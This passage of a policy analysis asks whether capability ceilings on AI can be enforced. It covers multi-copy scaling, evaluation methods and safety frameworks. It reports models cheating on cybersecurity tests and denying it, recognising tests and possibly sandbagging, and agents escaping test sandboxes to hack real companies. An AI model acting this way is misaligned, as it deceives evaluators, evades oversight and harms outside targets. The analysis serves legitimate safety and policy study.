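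The developer of a closed model can withhold its own tools and watch for customers who build replacements. Because the developer also controls the parameters, customers cannot combine supplied documents with unrestricted fine-tuning, which together defeated every protection O'Brien and colleagues tested. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control which tools users add or how they fine-tune it.

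Tool restrictions are most practical for a model that stays inside the company that made it, because the same staff control the model, the computers and the network, and nobody outside can simply restore the tools. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was restricting network and tool access for its model Astra, testing it in isolated environments, and monitoring what it did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Such restrictions can still fail by accident. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a configuration error gave models access to the real internet.

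## What many copies can do that one cannot

A company that has given a model every permitted tool can still run more copies of it. Extra copies can do more of the same work, finish a fixed amount of work sooner, or complete a task that no single copy could. Only the last of these breaks a ceiling on task difficulty. A ceiling meant to limit AI's impact can fail before then, because volume or speed is sometimes enough to cause harm.

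A single system could have made all of the booking company's repairs, but it would have taken about 500 times as long. That delay would inconvenience the company, but an attacker may have a deadline. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security repairs that had not yet reached users. Such an attack becomes less useful as people install the update, so an intruder with enough copies to finish in a day might succeed, while one copy working for a month would be too late.

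### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a task. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Chance with 500 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 69 |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | about 69,000 |
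| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

More attempts can turn a rare success into a near certainty. A language model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt is seldom exactly zero, so success in practice depends on whether that chance is high enough for the number of attempts someone can run.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made repeated sampling a standard way to study what many copies can do. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system was then 43%, so many attempts let a weaker model outperform the strongest models limited to one.

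But if the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The model evidently had a good chance on some faults and almost none on others. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once often rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Here, each tenfold increase in attempts added about 17 percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the formula gives for a uniform chance.

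Running more copies of a model helps less when the copies share errors. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of all attempts. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, it will solve about 99.3% of the problems after 500 independent attempts at each. If it has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others, it will solve only about 10%. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same misconceptions, so 500 copies are much less varied than 500 people.

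Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the failures. A check might accept every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, an accepted answer is right only about half the time. If 0.001% are correct, it is right about one time in 1,000, and making more attempts produces more accepted answers without raising the share that are right. For accepted answers to be reliable, the check must accept wrong answers much more rarely than the model produces correct ones.

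Taking a vote among the attempts does not solve this, because voting works only when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for programs with good tests and for formal proofs, where Brown and colleagues found that better coverage translated directly into better performance. It also helps with some attacks on computers, since an intruder can usually tell whether an attempt succeeded.

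### Teams at equal compute

Copies can also exchange messages, criticise one another's answers or divide a task. Researchers have often compared such a team with one attempt by a single model, although the team makes many more model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of extra computation. The team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared when the single model also got several attempts. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

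One of the nine studies had five agents answer questions and then debate. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, and a simple vote among the five agents' initial answers averaged 74.7%. After the agents debated, the average fell about three points to 71.5%, which was still higher than a single attempt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how this can happen. In each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer has a chance a of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a chance b of abandoning it. Discussion lowers accuracy when the share of agents who are initially right exceeds

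a / (a + b)

Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. The threshold is then 75%, and teams below it improve while teams above it get worse. A team that starts with 60% of its agents right reaches 66% after one round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The model assumes an agent's chance of switching does not depend on how many others disagree with it, which is probably too simple.

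*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in longer tasks that involve tools. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping tools, prompts and compute the same. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The type of task made a larger difference.

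| Task | Team's score relative to a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | up to 81% higher |
| Web browsing | up to 9% higher |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so a score that rises from 30% to 54% counts as an 80% gain. A financial question often splits into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning game, each step depends on the steps before it, and dividing a fixed budget among several agents leaves each with too little to think the plan through. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately with no one checking their results, and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked them. The statistical model behind these findings accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

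Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require a chain of linked facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses a long text poorly or when the team gets more compute. Both conditions are common in large projects, where one agent cannot attend to all the material at once and the owner can pay for more machines.

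These comparisons help in deciding how to use a fixed compute budget, but the budget grows as deployment expands. The poor results for teams also shouldn't reassure a regulator much, because a customer can use the same compute for separate attempts, which often work better.

### When copies hold different information

If every agent starts with the same information, messages between them cannot add any, although discussion may help them use what they have. *PACE* gives an example where the agents' information differs. Three agents each hold one random digit, either 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty.

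A single copy given all three digits could also answer, so the team gets around a limit on access without becoming more capable. This could still matter for a ceiling that depends on withholding information, because several users might each supply a part that looks harmless.

Agents sometimes fail to combine what they know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an open-weight model, agents debated multiple-choice problems after each had seen only part of the evidence. They scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a likely reason for some such failures: agents work well together when they use each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear reply, but struggle to cooperate as long-lived equals with no hierarchy.

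### What many agents contributed to two enormous proofs

Two mathematical projects in 2026 produced more work than a single copy could have finished in a useful time. Both translated a known proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In August, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. They wrote about six billion tokens, and the finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. In October, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes 24 days of work by dozens of agents and a proof of 43.1 million lines. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

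Having many agents was not enough. In the early attempts at Fermat, Anthropic reports, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which of these were ready to work on. The agents therefore needed much less conversation, which they find difficult.

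In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run. It was about 9.2 times as fast. A factor of 3 came from needing less output, and the remaining factor of about 3.1 from producing output faster. The team had perhaps 20 times as many agents as before, so speed increased much less than the number of agents. Even so, one agent writing at the average rate of these 1,000 would have needed more than three years to produce the same output.

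The newer model probably accounts for some of the reduced output. It also worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Anthropic made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers, and gave them a general database for claiming tasks and sharing notes. But the agents also received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. The two runs therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the better start. Running both models with the same materials and number of agents would help separate the two effects.

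People gave the agents little direction during the August run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. But the agents followed Wiles's argument as later mathematicians had simplified it, built on an existing library of formal mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Human mathematicians had already found the hardest ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, therefore thinks the achievement reveals nothing about mathematics itself.

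People had a larger part in the classification. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the initial blueprint they gave the agents. But this project went further beyond the published work than the Fermat one. The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, including an argument that had to be made differently, and the project produced a new result in group theory. Axiom's account does not separate the agents' contribution to that result from the staff's.

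Projects this large may have depended most on automatic checking. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, and those errors were independent, the chance that all the theorems were correct would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects invalid steps, so an agent can build on a theorem without trusting the agent that proved it.

Lean cannot determine whether an unproved statement is true, so the agents usually had another agent review a statement before working on it. This caught several false statements early. On the last day, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved, and the reviewer rechecked its reasoning and found a mistake. Copies of the same model evidently do not share every error, at least when they approach a problem in different ways. After the run, the team recompiled the whole proof outside the platform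 and ran two independent checking tools on it.

Dividing the work also led to waste. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. An organisation that pays for its own computing might find this repetition expensive, but it doesn't make the proof less valid.

In the Fermat project, each agent had to write only a small part of the proof, and the whole theorem was far beyond what one agent could write in 11 days. A ceiling based on how well a single copy handles one of the smaller theorems would not have accounted for what many copies could do together. One copy with the same database might still have finished the proof in several years. Researchers could test whether a team adds more than speed by choosing a smaller project and giving one agent the same records and total number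 of tokens as a team, with no deadline. If the team succeeded and the single agent still failed, the difference would not be explained by speed alone.

Neither project shows that teams would do as well on work that no program can check, where a mistake in one part may go unnoticed until others have built on it.

### How quickly the number of copies could grow

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The capacity to run agents can grow faster than computing capacity because newer systems can improve more at running models than they do in raw speed. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

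In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that hardware produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. A policy that capped only each copy's capability would still allow a very large increase in the amount of work AI does.

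This growth can also weaken a ceiling on difficulty. Suppose a group can make 500 attempts at a task, each with a 0.001% chance of succeeding, and the number of attempts it can make multiplies by 4.6 each year. Suppose also that the model stays the same, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check picks out a correct answer.

| Years of growth | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
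| 0 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2,300 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 10,580 | 10% |
| 3 | about 48,700 | 39% |
| 4 | about 223,900 | 89% |

Success at a task that was almost certainly out of reach at the start becomes likely within four years, even though the model does not improve. Slower growth or shared errors would delay this, perhaps by a long time. A regulator who wanted the ceiling to last would still have to ask how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task and how many attempts people will be able to make later.

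### Limits on the number of copies

The supply of computing power currently limits the number of copies. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as the main constraint on production, and note that data-centre construction could delay the use of finished chips. Epoch AI thinks a compute shortage is likely soon, especially for agents that work with a lot of text at once. Running a large team of agents also takes engineering. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs exhausted the available memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved the problem.

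A legal limit on the number of copies would mostly slow work down. If the Fermat team had been allowed 100 agents instead of 1,000, and each had written at the same rate, the work would have taken about 12 days instead of 28.7 hours. Similarly, 50 copies can make 500 attempts in ten rounds. Such a limit is useful when the delay gives defenders time to repair a flaw, but a patient user eventually reaches the same result. Preventing that result would require a limit on total attempts or on the total computation spent on one project.

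A limit per project would fit fairly well with a policy of expanding use, because millions of customers could each run a few agents while nobody could run a huge team on one problem. But it would have to be quite strict to prevent every large achievement, since Anthropic researchers formalised another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days using only three personal subscriptions. Aguirre's speed limit on cooperating copies, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, is far too high to prevent this.

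Whoever enforced a per-project limit would have to recognise which jobs belong to the same project. A customer could split a project among several accounts or companies, and 500 attempts at one problem might look like ordinary requests from 500 people. A ceiling on AI's overall impact would also need a limit on total use, which conflicts with the aim of letting deployment grow.

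## Whether tests can show how capable a model is

Nobody can account for the effects of longer reasoning, better scaffolds or extra copies without first knowing what a model can do today. Developers, governments and non-profits try to find this out with capability evaluations, which score the model on a set of tasks.

### How a capability evaluation works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on software tasks. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks so they can choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, and people review any run in which it may have cheated. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

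METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

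A genuine success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure is harder to interpret. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may be beyond it, or the scaffold may lack something they need, and testers can't tell which from six failures in a row. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs an upper bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities made without saying how testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

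Scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked. If testers miss the cheating, they credit a model with an ability it may not have. When enforcing a ceiling, overestimating a model is less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads a regulator to restrict the model too early instead of too late.

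### Where the elicitation gap comes from

A small inference budget can hide a good deal of a model's ability. In the booking example, a tester who allowed only one attempt per fault would have missed most of what the model could achieve in ten. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this effect for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by giving models much larger budgets than usual. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room for it, and submit further answers after the first. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks.

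| Benchmark | Usual token budget | AISI's budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

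No single correction would suit all of these tests. The usual budgets for software engineering were already large, which left little to gain from raising them. The usual budget for HealthBench was tiny, but using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the most they could do.

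Scores also depended on whether models could answer repeatedly and whether they got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told after each submission whether it was right raised their average score by 25.2 points, from about 25% to 50%. Without feedback, repeated answers raised it by 9.3 points. A typical model would therefore exceed a 40% ceiling only with feedback. A regulator should choose which score to use based on the danger. The score with feedback is relevant to hacking, because an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, but it is less relevant to a request for a recipe, which someone may have to try in a laboratory to learn whether it is right.

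McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. An evaluation with a fixed budget can therefore understate the capability of each new generation by more than it did the last.

The tests on the five benchmarks in the table used one simple scaffold, so a better one might have raised the scores further. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research, a safety lab, which observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the small model it was training much more once it had the scaffold described earlier, so a tester who had only seen Claude work without the scaffold would have underestimated it.

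Refusals also hide ability, since a model that refuses to plan an attack scores zero even if it could plan one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which removes this obstacle. Fine-tuning can also remove it, as OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss-120b showed. An outside tester who can only send requests to a finished model may be unable to do either.

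Testers sometimes have good reasons not to give a model everything an attacker would give it. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real targets. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that followed. The controls make testing safer, but an agent with restricted access may do less in a test than it could do for an attacker.

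### Tests that models outgrow

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Zero Energy therefore cannot show which Astra model is more capable, or how much better defended a network would have to be to keep them out. A regulator could use it to establish that both models are above a ceiling set at its level of difficulty, but not whether they are below a higher one.

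METR's time horizon estimates have the same problem. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a regulator with a 24-hour ceiling could not have told whether the model exceeded it.

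The human completion times behind these estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That stability is more useful for forecasting than for enforcing a ceiling, which depends on how capable a particular model is.

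The difficulty of a task for AI systems also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A rule that kept models at a tenth of the permitted horizon would give far less protection when that horizon is short.

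Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The estimate excludes the cost of designing the tasks. The next generation of models might also complete them all.

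### Work that no program can score

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress was still exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where the work required judgement.

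In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

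Judgement is hard to score automatically. This is a serious problem for a ceiling meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, because choosing a good research direction depends on judgement. A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert has to read each evaluation design, and experts may disagree about its quality. A regulator who relied on automatic scoring might therefore miss an improvement in research judgement, the ability that matters most for this kind of ceiling.

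Automatic scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard software test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Some of the difference could also be an elicitation gap, if employees gave the models less context or fewer attempts than the work needed. A ceiling based on present results at work would then allow more capability than intended, since better working methods could raise those results without a new model.

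METR now supplements its tests with information from inside companies. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this conclusion mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and interview with Anthropic. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

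METR later had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access to a company does not remove the uncertainty that tests leave.

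### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume the model is trying to do well. A model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, if it recognised a test and had a reason to score badly. A capability ceiling might give it that reason, because a high score would lead to restrictions on the model.

According to METR's progress report, AI systems typically detect when people are testing them, and they can and do behave better during tests. In November 2026, METR published an experiment in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two groups apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait.

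The evidence that models hide their abilities is weaker. METR warns only that capable models may moderate their performance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 that year, in which an AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviews of written reasoning will become less informative if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nobody knows how often models succeed in hiding their abilities, because a model that does so looks the same in tests as a less capable one.

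Testers can try to recover a hidden ability by training the model to do its best. Li and Liu's formula, described earlier, suggests that this should work if the model gives the right answer even occasionally, whether it was unable to answer reliably or unwilling to. OpenAI easily trained away gpt-oss-120b's refusals, which is encouraging, but a model that refuses is withholding openly, so this result doesn't show that training would also recover an ability the model hides.

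This training would have nothing to reward if a model withheld the right answer every time. Testers could instead train the model on correct examples, but if its score rose, they might not know whether they had uncovered an ability or taught one. The difference hardly matters for a ceiling, because if a short period of training lifts a model above the limit, someone else with the same access could do it too. The greater uncertainty is whether a model that recognised the retraining could also resist it. If it could, a low score after training would prove little.

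### What safety frameworks require

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks. It usually sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards required when a model reaches them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for the AI Act must give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

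*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39%. These scores describe written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

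The risk management standard behind the criteria accounts for improvements made after training. Under the standard, thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, and developers should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. But a margin has to be measured from a number, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

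Anthropic's framework of July 2026 defines its threshold for AI research by the pace of progress instead of a test score. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. This threshold captures the effects of scaffolds, long reasoning and many copies without a separate test for each.

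Its drawback is that a company may recognise the acceleration only after it has begun. Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it might be about to reach the threshold, and Cotra thinks it had already done so.

### What a particular actor could elicit

Under the alternative standard from Goemans and colleagues, testers estimate what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, so they must specify the actor. It might be a team of five engineers with $100,000 and six months, who can use the model but not retrain it. Testers would give a comparable team the same access and money, and record how the model's performance rises as the team spends more.

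McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting such a curve instead of a single score. Its low end indicates what people with few resources could do, and its high end what well-funded groups could do. If the curve levels off before the assumed budget runs out, a regulator can have some confidence in the result for the methods tried. If it is still rising, as it was on the hacking challenges, an actor with a slightly larger budget would get a higher result.

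The same money also buys more over time. If better software makes inference three times cheaper each year, the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, a user who can afford 1 million tokens per problem today will be able to afford 10 million in about two years. The same increase in tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath. An assessment of this kind therefore needs to state an expiry date as well as a budget.

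Someone also has to choose what kind of actor to assume is using the model. A developer that wants its model to stay under a ceiling would benefit from assuming an actor with a small budget, a simple scaffold and little expertise, and it could defend each assumption as realistic. A regulator would do better to set these assumptions before the developer knows the results.

### Working out a safety margin

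Even a perfect test covers only the methods that exist at the time. Suppose the ceiling is 150 on the ECI and new methods of post-training raise a model by 6.9 points a year, the rate Ivanov estimated for open-weight models at a fixed pretraining loss. If testers return every six months, the possible gain between tests is

6.9 × 0.5 = 3.45 points

The model must therefore start at least 3.5 points below the ceiling, at 146.5 or lower.

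This margin covers only one interval between tests. A model that starts at 146.5 and improves as expected will be almost exactly at the ceiling when the testers return, so its owner would have to withdraw it. To stay in use for two years, it would have to start 13.8 points below the ceiling, at about 136. More frequent tests would not reduce this 13.8-point margin, but testers would find out sooner if a model was improving faster than expected.

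Other assumptions give very different margins:

| Assumption | Margin in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 6.9 points a year, retested after six months | 3.5 |
| 9.0 points a year, the top of Ivanov's range, retested after six months | 4.5 |
| 6.9 points a year, six months plus three months to withdraw the model | 5.2 |
| 24 points a year, the rate from GPT-4o to o3, retested after six months | 12 |
| 6.9 points a year, an open-weight model in use for five years | 34.5 |

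The last figure is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An open-weight model needs such a wide margin because nobody can recall downloaded copies if it later fails a retest.

None of these margins includes capability that the testers missed on the first day. If a better scaffold could already have added five points, the smallest margin should be 8.5 instead of 3.5. It would need to be larger still to allow for uncertainty in the score.

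Ivanov's rate is also an imperfect guide to a single model. He compared different models released at different times, and much of the improvement probably came from training that only a developer or the user of an open-weight model can do. For a closed model that its developer doesn't train further, 6.9 points a year may be too high. But the rate is an average, so it can be too low when a new method brings several years' worth of improvement at once, as learning to reason at length did. A model may also become much better at one dangerous task while its score on a general index hardly changes, so each such task would need its own margin. A margin on a single model's score also doesn't cover what people can achieve by running thousands of copies.

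The best open-weight models have recently gained 13.3 points a year from all sources, so a developer that stays 3.5 points below the ceiling gives up about three months of progress, and one that stays 13.8 points below it gives up about a year. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the smaller margin was enough.

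## Whether limits can be enforced on companies and countries that object

A company that rejects a capability limit outright, rather than arguing for a smaller safety margin, would comply only if someone could force it to. The main laws and accords on frontier AI give nobody a general power to do that. They call for tests, reports or safeguards, but none forbids developers from building a model above a stated level of capability.

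The part of the EU's AI Act that most resembles a limit is its threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but may still train a model a hundred times larger. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over 300 times what the MIRI draft would allow in one post-training run. Fine-tuning rarely uses nearly that much, so few people who retrain a model will reach the one-third threshold. A customer who only builds a scaffold can't reach it, because scaffolding uses no training compute.

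California's SB 53 penalises a company for violating its own published safety framework, so it would enforce a ceiling only if the company had promised one. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans and incident reports. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind what they consider the three strongest state laws, describes recent hacking by AI agents as a "warning shot".

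Federal policy is mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October analysis. But the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models that month show that the government can stop a domestic company quickly.

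On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord acknowledges that laws may follow. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulatory. Because the auditor assesses whether the controls work, a company could pass its audit while its models became more capable each month.

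Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

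### OpenAI's pauses

Companies can also restrain themselves, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company therefore slowed Astra's development.

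OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other research jobs had to wait until they met stricter security requirements.

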